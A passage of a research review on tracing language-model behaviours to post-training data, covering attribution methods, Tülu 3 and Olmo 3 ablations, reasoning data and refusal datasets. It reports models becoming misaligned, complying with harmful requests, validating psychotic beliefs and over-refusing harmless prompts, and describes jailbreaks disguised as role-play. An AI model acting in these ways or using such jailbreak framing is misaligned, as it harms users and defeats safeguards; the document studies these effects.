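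The formula assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss. Developers stop training language models well before that, and many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. The usual remedy replaces $H$ with $G+\lambda I$, where $G$ is a simplified Hessian with no negative curvature and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. This makes the calculation well defined, but the score then estimates the effect of fitting $z$ a little more closely while the model's weights and outputs stay near their present values. Leaving a third of the mixture out from the start is a much larger change, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* warns that such a local estimate probably misses large reorganizations of what a model has learned.

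*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well the estimate predicts the effects of real changes to SFT data. It used EK-FAC to find the examples with the most influence on abstention, which means declining to answer a question with no known answer. Across four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting the selected 2.5 percent of the data, or doubling its weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples shifted abstention as intended, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The scores had apparently located prompts where the model is easy to change, not necessarily the data that had produced the behavior.

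Examples can also score high without displaying the behavior. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical pattern or fact. The examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but some didn't contain the pattern or fact. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that standard influence functions give high scores to examples with similar syntax. Its alternative replaces the log-probability in $g$ with a direction inside the model that represents the trait, and the top examples are then closer in meaning to the behavior.

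LESS, the other widely used gradient score, drops the Hessian and follows the course of training. A single step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$. To a first approximation, the loss on a target example $z'$ then changes by

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z',\theta)^{\top}\nabla\ell(z,\theta),$$

so training on $z$ helps with $z'$ when the two gradients point the same way. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted this to the way developers actually fine-tune language models. Their score is

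$$\mathrm{LESS}(z,z')=\sum_{i}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\big(\nabla\ell(z',\theta_i),\,u(z,\theta_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after pass $i$ over the data, $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that pass, and $u$ is the update that the common optimizer Adam would make from the example. The cosine corrects a bias. When the loss is an average over tokens, long responses tend to have small gradients, and a plain dot product strongly favors short ones. However, the cosine also discards how hard each example pushes on the weights, so a sum of LESS scores can't serve as a forecast of how much a behavior will change.

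To save compute, Xia and colleagues first train a small set of add-on weights (a LoRA adapter) for four passes over a random 5 percent of the data. They compute gradients only for the adapter and compress each one to 8,192 numbers by random projection. Training on the top-scoring 5 percent of about 270,000 instruction examples often gave better results on a target skill than training on all of them. The selected examples are therefore enough to teach the skill, but a model trained on all the data may have learned it from other examples.

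### Probes

A probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For each behavior, Rosser and Lee had Olmo 3 32B write responses that showed the behavior strongly and responses that showed the opposite. They fitted a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart and used its direction $\hat w$, scaled to length one, to score each training document:

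$$s(z)=\hat w^{\top}\big(a(z)-\mu\big)$$

Here $a(z)$ is the document's average activation and $\mu$ is the mean over all training documents.

This takes one forward pass per document and no gradients. It assumes that the model represents the behavior along a single direction and that a document lying far along that direction teaches the behavior. The second assumption can easily fail. If the model already assigns a polite sentence high probability, training on it changes almost nothing, yet the sentence scores high on a politeness probe. Because the formula subtracts $\mu$, the scores average zero over the mixture, so the probe can rank sources against one another but can't show whether the mixture as a whole strengthens or weakens the behavior.

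### Activation differences

With preference pairs there is a natural contrast to exploit. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares the direction in which a model's behavior moved with the direction from a rejected response to a chosen one. For $m$ prompts on which the model's responses changed during DPO, the behavior vector is

$$b=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big[a(x_k,y_k^{\text{after}})-a(x_k,y_k^{\text{before}})\big],$$

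where $y_k^{\text{before}}$ and $y_k^{\text{after}}$ are the responses of the SFT and DPO checkpoints to prompt $x_k$. Each training pair has its own vector, $d=a(x,y_w)-a(x,y_l)$, and its score is $\cos(b,d)$. All the activations come from the SFT checkpoint. (Goodfire calls $b$ a probe, although no one trains a classifier to get it.)

Subtraction largely removes what the two responses share, such as the topic, much as the DPO loss does. This approach assumes that training moves the model in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one. Because cosine similarity ignores the length of the difference vector, a pair of responses that barely differ can score as high as a pair that differ sharply.

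SFT data have no rejected response, so a method needs a substitute. Rosser and Lee measured how SFT shifts the model's activations on a document, and compared that shift with the average shift on prompts that elicit the behavior. Another option is to subtract the response the model would have given to the same prompt.

Goodfire developed the method on a case in which OLMo 2 began to comply with certain harmful requests during DPO. Scoring all 378,000 pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a version of LESS adapted to DPO and $500 for a judge model. Goodfire also ranked the 20 models that wrote the responses by the percentage of each model's chosen responses in the 3,000 top-scoring pairs. Four scoring methods, two based on activations and two on a judge, each produced a different list of the four worst models. A ranking of sources can therefore depend on details of the scoring method,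 and only retraining can show which list is best.

### Judge ratings

The simplest method is to have a judge model read and score each example. For preference pairs, Goodfire had GPT-5-mini rate the toxicity of each response from 0 to 100, then subtracted the rejected response's rating from the chosen response's. Rosser and Lee had Gemini 3 Flash rate SFT documents from $-5$ to $5$. They prompted the judge to ignore the topic and look for patterns in the response that could indirectly encourage the behavior.

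A judge doesn't use the model being trained, so an example gets the same rating whatever the base model already does. The method assumes that a reader can tell from an example's text what a model will learn from it. *LoRIF*, which uses a judge to check the examples that gradient scores retrieve, cautions that relevance ratings do not directly measure causal influence.

Rosser and Lee compared all four kinds of score on a mixture in which they knew which data was responsible for the model's behavior. They combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Fine-tuning on such advice causes emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They used each score to choose 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model without them.

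| Removal by | Share of the financial advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation difference | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0.0% |

With 800 test answers per model, the gap between EK-FAC and random choice is within sampling error. Filtering by the activation score removed slightly less of the bad advice than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment, so the method that finds the most bad examples doesn't necessarily find those that contribute most to misalignment. Differences between training runs could also explain part of the difference in misalignment.

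The test suits judges well because the planted data are obviously bad and make up half the mixture. When Rosser and Lee used the same scores on ordinary Olmo 3 data, removing the top-scoring examples mostly worked no better than removing random ones. The main exception was refusal.

### Can the data predict a change before training?

Attribution normally starts from a behavior that someone has already noticed. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), a longer account of the value study by Sun and colleagues, instead tries to predict how training on a dataset will change a model, using the dataset and the model as it was before that training.

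The study ranks 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity", at each stage of Olmo 3 Instruct. It uses 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. A judge compares the model's answer with a scale of example responses and records which value the answer favors more. A Bradley–Terry model then gives each value $i$ a strength $v_i$ such that value $i$ beats value $j$ with probability $\sigma(v_i-v_j)$, the same form that DPO assumes for people's preferences. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* found that such rankings predicted unseen comparisons with 62.4 percent accuracy for OpenAI's o4-mini and 88.1 percent for xAI's Grok 4, where chance is 50 percent.

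Olmo's ranking changed most during Instruct SFT and DPO, less during the earlier SFT on reasoning data, and least during reinforcement learning. To predict the changes, the study represents each value as a direction $c_i$ in activation space, derived from the example responses. It represents each training example as a difference $d$, which is the chosen response minus the rejected one for DPO, and the dataset response minus the model's own for SFT. The predicted change in value $i$ is the average of $d^{\top}c_i$ over the dataset. Only the order of these predictions is meaningful, because nearly any dataset might align with some generic component of every $c_i$.

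For the DPO stage, Sun and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes across 265 values, where 1 would mean the same order. But the values don't move independently. For many of them, the example response that expresses the value most strongly is a refusal, such as declining to copy something out of respect for intellectual property. Most of the change during DPO came from Olmo refusing less often, so a method that detected only this shift could put most of the values in roughly the right order.

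*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tries to remove this confounder with new questions that don't lead to refusals. The changes still correlate with refusal, though less, which suggests a broader safety factor behind both. The method sometimes beats a ranking based on refusal alone, and it also predicts whether refusals will rise or fall. Activations gave better predictions for DPO, while a general text-embedding model gave better ones for SFT. On a dataset of buggy code that made some safety-related values decline, the text embeddings failed because the code looks harmless from its text alone, but the activations achieved a moderate correlation. Using 1 percent of a dataset gave similar predictions to using all of it, so whatever the method detects is spread throughout the data.

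Olmo became less safe after training on HH-Harmless, a preference dataset meant to teach harmlessness. The method had predicted the opposite because the dataset's chosen responses are safer than its rejected ones. But the chosen responses were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written on its own, and the chosen-minus-rejected difference doesn't measure that gap. The study describes its overall results as "somewhat inconclusive" and suggests that its approximations may be too simple.

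The study also argues against relying on rankings at all. After DPO, Olmo had learned to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The highest-scoring preference pair seems to explain this because it rewarded compliance over refusal, but the lowest-scoring pair rewarded refusal over compliance. Every behavior has a highest-scoring example, whatever caused it, and a ranking does not show why the examples that opposed the behavior failed to prevent it.

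Averaging over the dataset partly answers this objection because it weighs opposing examples against each other. In one experiment, fine-tuning on only the safer half of WildChat made the model safer than fine-tuning on all of it, as one would expect if opposing examples partly cancel. But averaging counts every example as relevant to every prompt, and a model may learn different responses for different kinds of prompt.

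### Habits from incidental patterns

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how that happens. Developers build each dataset to teach one behavior, but its prompts often share accidental features, such as a phrase or a layout, and the model can learn to treat these as cues for the behavior.

Tülu 3's mixture includes CoCoNot, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back on users. Around 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and are paired with responses that deny the attribution. Tülu 3 learned to deny true attributions in the same format too, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Examples elsewhere in the mixture that affirm true facts evidently did little to prevent this. When Murray and colleagues retrained the model without the 250 examples,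 false denials became less common. Adding true attributions in the same format also reduced them. Removing the rest of CoCoNot lowered the rate further, so the behavior depended on other CoCoNot examples too.

Murray and colleagues built SURF to find such habits without access to a model's weights. It starts from a written description of a failure, such as refusing a harmless request, and a large list of prompt attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes, and a judge scores the target model's responses from 0 to 100 for how badly they fail. Attributes from the highest-scoring prompts become more likely in the next round, and the search continues until scores level off.

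SURF found misplaced behaviors in every model tested. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. For Tülu 3, 97 percent of the prompts returned by the search for over-refusal triggered it. These prompts were selected for failure, so the rate doesn't indicate how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

A second tool, TURF, traces a failure to the training data, which is possible only for open mixtures. Beforehand, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each response, and an algorithm sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. For a given failure, TURF then proceeds in four steps:

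1. One judge describes the faulty response without knowing what is wrong with it, and another picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure.
2. A similarity search finds the 1,000 closest response descriptions in the training data.
3. TURF counts which clusters of prompt descriptions occur most often among those training examples.
4. The likely trigger is the feature of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

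When Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code in reply to formally worded questions, TURF identified "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" as the trigger, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the mixture, and 85 percent of those uses are in a single coding dataset. A small source can also affect behavior. Tülu 3 learned from just 220 prompts that Ai2 made it, and it sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models too.

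TURF counts how common a prompt feature is among examples with the behavior, so a feature that is common throughout the mixture could get a high count without being linked to the behavior. The trigger is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by changing prompts or data, and Murray and colleagues did both. NuminaMath, a math source that makes up 6.8 percent of the mixture, has LaTeX typesetting code in 23 percent of its prompts, compared with 0.07 percent in the other math sets, and 65 percent of its responses use a Python algebra library. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the output. Adding LaTeX to math problems without changing their content raised the model's use of the library by half and lowered its accuracy. In another test, when 1,500 logic questions were laid out like Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, its answers were 70 percent shorter and its accuracy fell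 by 14 percent. Qwen2 7B, which had different training data, hardly changed.

The clearest test of the data involved the closing phrase "I hope it is correct", which follows 93 percent of the two-part math questions in Tülu 3's mixture, more than 100,000 examples. Models trained with the phrase removed from the data never used it. Rosser and Lee saw the opposite when they deleted bold type from Olmo 3's data, probably because bold type, unlike the phrase, is not confined to one part of one mixture.

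TURF searches only SFT data, although Murray and colleagues observed the failures in the finished model. They compared Tülu 3's checkpoints and found that DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these behaviors and weakened others, but they could not find a rule to predict which. The behaviors also appeared in the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions, which share the same SFT data, with no consistent trend by size.

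## Which instruction data build reasoning and other skills?

Skills are the easiest behaviors to trace, because most skill tests have right answers and developers often build a dataset for one particular skill. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic comparison using the single-source design. They fine-tuned Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA base model separately on each of 12 instruction datasets.

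No dataset gave the best results on every benchmark. CoT, a set of tasks with step-by-step solutions written by people, raised the GSM8K score from 14.5 to 40.0. It also gave the highest score on BigBenchHard (BBH), a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. Flan gave the highest score on MMLU, and SuperNI, another collection of older language tasks, gave the highest on TyDiQA, which has questions in 11 languages. ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations that users had shared online, gave the highest score on AlpacaEval.

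A dataset's subject only partly predicted which skills it improved. Code-Alpaca, a programming dataset, raised the HumanEval score from 28.6 to 34.2, but GPT4-Alpaca, a general dataset, raised it to 36.6. GPT4-Alpaca has the same 52,002 prompts as the older Alpaca dataset, but its responses come from GPT-4 instead of a weaker OpenAI model. Training on GPT-4's responses gave higher scores than training on the weaker model's responses on HumanEval (36.6 versus 29.9) and GSM8K (16.5 versus 9.5), but a lower score on TyDiQA (23.5 versus 31.1).

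Many datasets left the model worse than the base model. Wang and colleagues write that most of the datasets lowered both GSM8K and TyDiQA scores. In their results, TyDiQA fell with eight of the 12 datasets, but GSM8K fell with six and rose with six. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test of only 200 questions and a standard error of about 2.5 points, so small changes such as Code-Alpaca's one-point loss mean little. With SuperNI, GSM8K fell from 14.5 to 4.0 and BBH from 39.3 to 4.5, losses far too large to be due to chance.

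Wang and colleagues suggest that the model forgot step-by-step reasoning and other languages because most of the datasets contain little of either. The model may instead have kept the ability but stopped using it. SuperNI's responses average 39 tokens, and a model that has learned to answer so briefly will not write out its steps. But brevity can't be the whole explanation, because both scores rose after training on Flan, whose responses are even shorter.

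The drops in score did not carry over to mixtures. A mixture of seven datasets scored 45.6 on TyDiQA, above the base model's 43.2, although four of the seven had lowered the score when used alone. The mixture also had the highest average of any model in the comparison, 45.2 against 42.0 for ShareGPT. Testing a dataset alone may therefore reveal that it can teach a skill, but it poorly predicts how much the dataset will hurt performance in a mixture.

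### Removing data from Tülu 3

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues ran the leave-one-out test by removing four groups of data, one at a time, from the finished SFT mixture of 939,344 examples and retraining the 8B model each time. The groups were WildChat (100,000 examples), the three safety datasets (about 111,000), the persona data (about 285,000) and the math data (about 334,000). A language model wrote the persona prompts from the viewpoint of invented people, such as a machine learning researcher. They cover math, Python and precise instructions, and the math group includes the persona math.

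| Benchmark | Full mixture | No WildChat | No safety data | No persona data | No math data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 62.2 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 46.8 | 45.2 | 45.5 | 48.9 | 47.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.9 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 86.2 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
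| HumanEval+ (stricter tests) | 81.4 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 64.1 |
| DROP (reading) | 61.3 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| MATH (competition math) | 31.5 | 31.8 | 32.6 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 53.6 | 70.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 7.5 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.0 |
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 | 95.2 | 74.7 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
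| Average | 60.1 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 58.2 |

Only five of the 48 changes are larger than 3 points, and all five are on tests of what the removed data were meant to teach. These changes are on GSM8K and MATH without the math data, IFEval without the persona data, AlpacaEval without WildChat, and safety without the safety data. The other 43 changes range from −2.7 to +2.1 points.

Most of those 43 are too small to interpret. The 8B model's average score varies by about 0.15 points between seeds. If the errors on the 12 benchmarks were independent, that would imply noise of about 0.5 points on a typical benchmark, and a difference between two single runs would need to exceed about 1.5 points to stand out from the noise. The baseline score of 60.1 in the first column is also slightly lucky, because Lambert and colleagues kept the best of five seeds as their final model, and the five average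 59.9. A lucky baseline may explain why IFEval fell by 1.8 to 2.7 points in all three runs that kept the persona instructions, although the WildChat, safety and math data removed in those runs could each help the model follow precise instructions.

Without WildChat, ten of the 12 scores fell, and the overall average dropped by 1.2 points, well beyond the seed noise. Ordinary conversation seems to help a little with many skills, though the individual changes in the table are too small to show which ones.

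Lambert and colleagues call the safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that it affects safety but has little effect on other skills. Removing it lowered the safety score by 18.4 points. The other 11 benchmarks fell by an average of 0.6 points, but about 0.2 of that is probably because the baseline scored high by chance, and the remainder is within the noise. Removing persona or math data changed safety by less than a point. WildChat may be an exception, since safety rose by 2.1 points without it, but that is close to the smallest difference one pair of runs can show.

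Orthogonality in this sense was found in one mixture, where the other 828,000 examples were enough to teach the skills without the safety data. Safety data might still affect skills in a mixture that lacks those examples.

The math results are also easy to misread. Removing the persona data removed about 220,000 math problems, two thirds of the math category, yet GSM8K rose by 0.6 points and MATH fell by only 1.4. (Lambert and colleagues' text lists GSM8K among the scores that dropped, but their table shows it rising.) Removing all the math data lowered GSM8K by 12.1 points and MATH by 8.0. The two remaining sources, OpenMathInstruct 2 and NuminaMath, may account for nearly all of the gain from math data, or the persona problems may provide much the same training and be redundant only while those two are present. A run with the persona math but without the other two sources would show which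 explanation is right.

Without any math data, the model still answered 64.1 percent of GSM8K correctly, so most of that skill comes from elsewhere, with pretraining one likely source. *MixtureVitae* (2025) trained models on 100 billion tokens from a pretraining corpus, leaving out one part of the corpus at a time. Removing the instruction, reasoning and math data lowered GSM8K accuracy from 47 percent to 3 percent, while removing the web text lowered it only to 41 percent.

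The persona instructions have the largest effect for their size. The 29,980 examples make up 3 percent of the mixture, and removing them along with the other persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19.2 points. But Lambert and colleagues generated these instructions from the 25 constraint types that IFEval defines, so part of the gain comes from training on the kinds of constraint it tests.

### Adding data to Olmo 3's reasoning mixture

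In the add-one-in tests for Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues started with an internal version of OLMo 2 and used 100,000 reasoning examples from OpenThoughts3 as the base mix. They added one category of data at a time, and also tried replacing the code in the base mix with code from two other sources.

| Benchmark | Base mix | + Aya (multilingual) | + WildChat and OpenAssistant | + Persona instructions | + Safety | + SYNTHETIC-2 | Code swapped for Nemotron | Code swapped for Python Algorithms |
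|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.4 | 54.4 | 58.3 | 64.1 | 53.8 | 66.5 | 48.6 | 48.0 |
| BBH | 48.7 | 55.7 | 53.3 | 55.1 | 49.7 | 54.0 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| GPQA | 31.0 | 33.9 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 35.5 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| Zebra | 21.0 | 22.7 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 22.0 | 27.8 | 19.3 | 15.9 |
| MATH | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 82.0 | 74.4 | 72.1 |
| HumanEval | 35.4 | 30.5 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 31.7 | 39.6 | 22.6 | 30.5 |
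| MBPP | 34.7 | 36.0 | 38.4 | 33.9 | 33.1 | 39.7 | 26.2 | 37.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 19.0 | 30.2 | 38.5 | 34.2 | 33.0 | 26.9 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| IFEval | 35.7 | 39.6 | 48.8 | 70.4 | 40.9 | 53.4 | 26.6 | 29.4 |
| Average | 39.2 | 41.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 40.9 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 36.9 |

(Zebra is ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, and MBPP is a second test of short Python programs.)

All five additions raised MMLU, BBH, AlpacaEval and IFEval scores. The most surprising gain is the 11.7 points on MMLU from persona instructions, since exercises in counting paragraphs can hardly teach that much law or biology. More plausibly, a model trained only on long reasoning traces was bad at finishing and giving its answer in the required form, and almost any varied data corrected this. If so, part of each gain comes from learning to behave like an assistant, which several other sources could also have taught.

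Persona instructions also lowered the HumanEval score from 35.4 to 25.0, a loss of about 17 of its 164 problems, but MBPP fell by only 0.8 points. A general loss of programming skill should have affected both tests. HumanEval also fell with multilingual, chat and safety data, so either the base mix had a lucky score on it or something specific to that test changed, such as the format of the answers.

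Ettinger and colleagues included at least part of every dataset they tested in the final mixture, because each generally helped on at least one benchmark. With nine benchmarks, this is a very weak requirement. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, a dataset with no effect would meet it 99.8 percent of the time. Most of the additions easily exceed it, but the Nemotron code beat the code it replaced only on GPQA, the noisiest benchmark in the set, by 2.0 points. Python Algorithms, which became the largest code source in Olmo 3 Think, raised MBPP by 3.1 points and lowered HumanEval by 4.9. Both datasets were tested as replacements for other code data, so they may still help as additions.

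### Where the two designs agree

Besides their design, the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 experiments differ in their base models, and only Olmo's responses contain reasoning traces. Tülu's persona group includes math and code, and SYNTHETIC-2 is the stand-in for math for Olmo. The direction and rough size of the effects are still worth comparing. A positive number means the data raised the score.

| Data | Benchmark | Tülu 3, leave-one-out | Olmo 3, add-one-in |
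|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | IFEval | +19.2 | +34.7 |
| Math | MATH | +8.0 | +7.4 |
| WildChat | AlpacaEval | +4.9 | +19.5 |
| WildChat | IFEval | +2.7 | +13.1 |
| WildChat | HumanEval | +0.9 | −6.7 |
| Safety | AlpacaEval | 0.0 | +14.0 |
| Safety | MATH | −1.1 | −0.4 |

The different study designs show that persona instructions improve precise instruction-following, math data improve math, and real conversations improve chat. They also show that chat and safety data have almost no effect on competition math performance.

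The Olmo and Tülu results differ on side effects. Safety data added 14 points on AlpacaEval to Olmo's small reasoning mix but nothing to the full Tülu mixture. Redundancy would explain the difference, since Olmo's base mix contains no ordinary conversation, so even safety examples teach the model something about answering users, while Tülu already had plenty of data for that. Off-target gains in an add-one-in table are therefore weak evidence for deciding what to drop from a finished mixture.

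### Questions, teachers and answers

The OpenThoughts3 data in Olmo 3's base mix came out of more than 1,000 experiments that Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran for *OpenThoughts* to find out what makes good reasoning data. Each experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant from Alibaba, on about 31,600 examples for one subject. The scores below are averages over eight math, code and science benchmarks.

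| Choice | Better option | Worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Source of code questions | 38.8 (best of 27) | 21.6 (worst) |
| Source of math questions | 38.1 (best of 21) | 24.4 (worst) |
| Number of code sources | 41.3 (top 2) | 36.4 (top 16) |
| Teacher for math | 44.2 (QwQ-32B) | 41.6 (DeepSeek R1) |
| Answers per science question | 36.2 (16) | 35.0 (1) |
| Selection of math answers | 41.6 (random) | 40.0 (GPT-verified) |

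The source of the questions mattered most. DeepSeek R1 wrote all the answers in those comparisons, so the 17-point range among code sources comes from the questions. But the leading sources were nearly tied. The top three for code scored 38.8, 38.4 and 37.7, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4. Questions from people, models and a combination of the two all did well, and no type consistently won. Filtering the questions within a source also helped, and the best filters beat random selection by about 4 to 6 points. They kept the code questions that a language model rated hardest and the math questions that drew its longest answers.

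Guha and colleagues conclude from the third row that quality matters more than diversity. The test can't fully separate the two, because they added sources in order of rank, so the mixture of 16 necessarily contained worse ones.

The choice of teacher model had a smaller effect. Students of QwQ-32B did better than students of DeepSeek R1, even though R1 itself averages slightly higher on the full set of benchmarks (65.3 against 64.2). A poorly matched teacher can still produce a very weak student. A student of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 0.5 on code, largely because that teacher often omits the markers the scoring program uses to find code, and the student evidently learned to omit them too. Formatting was not the only problem, since this student also scored well below R1's student on science (37.2 against 46.5).

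The number of answers per question barely mattered at a fixed dataset size. A model trained on sixteen answers to each of about 2,000 questions did at least as well on science as one trained on a single answer to each of 31,600. Collecting several answers per question is therefore a convenient way to enlarge a dataset when good questions are scarce, which explains why math problems recur up to 16 times in Olmo 3's data.

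The reasoning itself seems essential. Guha and colleagues removed passages of self-reflection, often marked by words such as "wait", from 12,000 examples. The average trace shrank from 11,593 tokens to 328, and the trained model's average score on four benchmarks fell from 51.4 to 26.3. When they kept self-reflection but dropped every trace longer than 2,048 tokens, the average score was 34.2, although this also left fewer examples.

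In one experiment, Guha and colleagues directly tested whether gains measured on a single source persist in a mixture. Models trained on two different code datasets scored 47.3 and 36.7 on GPQA, the set of hard science questions. When the researchers mixed each dataset with the same science data, both models scored 52.7. Adding the science data removed the difference, much as the side effects of safety data disappeared in Tülu 3.

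*NebulaExp-8B* (2026), from ZTE, also compares subjects. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 100,000 math examples, 100,000 code examples or 150,000 general text examples, with all responses rewritten by Qwen models. The model trained on general text scored 91.0 on MATH-500, a sample of MATH problems, and the one trained on math scored 90.3. But the math model scored higher on AIME 2024, a harder competition, with 42.5 against 31.7. On logic puzzles, the general text model scored 63.9 and the math model 26.3.

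The ZTE team hypothesizes that long, orderly text teaches sustained reasoning whatever its subject, but warns that some of the general examples may resemble the test puzzles. The team also reports no scores for the base model before fine-tuning, so much of the 91 on MATH-500 may predate fine-tuning. Models trained on each of the three datasets followed precise instructions less well than Alibaba's own assistant version of the model. Adding instruction-following data to a mixture nearly closed the gap, which agrees with the findings of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

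The studies conflict on whether training on wrong answers harms a model. When the ZTE team took a 100,000-example set and removed the 7.1 percent of examples that failed a correctness check, the AIME 2025 score rose from 22.1 to 29.2 and the IFEval score from 81.2 to 83.4. But Guha and colleagues found no filter that clearly beat keeping every example. In an earlier version of their dataset, verification lowered a 7B model's average score from 45.0 to 41.9 and raised a 32B model's from 62.1 to 64.5.

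A checker that discards wrong answers may also discard hard questions, because teachers fail on them more often. The balance between these two effects could differ between datasets and models. The ZTE result is also uncertain, because the gain on AIME 2025 amounts to about two of the 30 problems, and the comparison gives one score for each dataset with no estimate of seed noise.

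## Where do refusals come from, and which data weaken them?

Refusals are harder to trace than skills because a model can refuse too much as well as too little. Researchers therefore test models on both harmful and harmless prompts. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, has 200 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that it should answer, according to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). A dataset that raises or lowers both refusal rates only makes the model more or less cautious. To make the model better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, a dataset has to raise the refusal rate on harmful prompts and lower it on harmless ones.

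### What the safety datasets contain

Tülu 3's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7 without its three safety datasets, so together they teach refusal. However, their prompts are quite different from each other.

WildGuardMix was built as training data for a moderation model. Its 86,759 training items include direct and disguised requests, both harmful and harmless, and the responses include both refusals and compliant answers, according to *WildGuard* (2024). For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues took 50,000 of the prompts and had GPT-4o write new responses, because weaker models had written the originals. Tülu 3 therefore learned what to refuse partly from GPT-4o's responses. WildJailbreak supplies another 50,000 prompts. Many are jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example as a role-play or a hypothetical, to get past a model's refusals. Others disguise a harmless request in the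 same way.

CoCoNot, with 10,983 prompts, covers requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfill, often for reasons unrelated to harm. Of the 6,526 CoCoNot prompts in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2,596 raise safety concerns. The rest treat the model as a person (1,500), leave out necessary information (1,092), ask for something the model can't do (1,049) or have no definite answer (289). Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* lists admitting an inability and adding a disclaimer as appropriate responses, alongside refusal. This breadth makes it less surprising that Murray and colleagues traced false denials about inventors to CoCoNot.

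Without any of these datasets, the safety score is still 74.7. Two other 8B models that Lambert and colleagues tested, trained from Llama 3 base models on different SFT mixtures, scored only 43.5 and 47.8, so something in the rest of Tülu 3's mixture probably supports refusal. It could be general conversation data, which often contains refusals by the chatbot that wrote the replies. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, used a keyword filter to remove such refusals from a general mixture before adding its own safety data, so that the model wouldn't learn contradictory rules. But removing WildChat, the main conversational source in Tülu 3, raised the safety score by 2.1 points, so WildChat doesn't seem to be responsible.

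Refusal is easier to trace to training data than most behaviors. Rosser and Lee found that filtering Olmo 3's SFT data rarely changed the model's behaviors, with refusal the main exception.

### How harmless prompts limit over-refusal

In *The Art of Saying No*, which introduced CoCoNot, Brahman and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning existing assistants only on requests they should decline could cause over-refusal and lower their general abilities. Training only a LoRA adapter struck a better balance.

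The other remedy is to add contrasting prompts, which resemble requests the model should decline but which it should answer. CoCoNot's test data has 1,001 prompts for noncompliance and a contrast set of 379, according to Inspect Evals' *The Art of Saying No*. Lambert and colleagues say that contrasting prompts like CoCoNot's helped keep Tülu 3 from refusing safe requests, though the size of the effect can't be determined from their single safety average.

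The contrasting prompts need to be hard. According to *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), over-refusal occurs mainly on harmless requests with the role-play or hypothetical framing of a jailbreak, rather than on prompts that look harmless. Training on equal numbers of these requests and real jailbreaks gave a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests than training on jailbreaks alone, though slightly more attacks succeeded. The resulting models still refused 30 to 66 percent of the harmless prompts with jailbreak framing. Training on the hardest half of the harmful prompts protected better against attacks than training on a random half, but led to more refusals of harmless requests.

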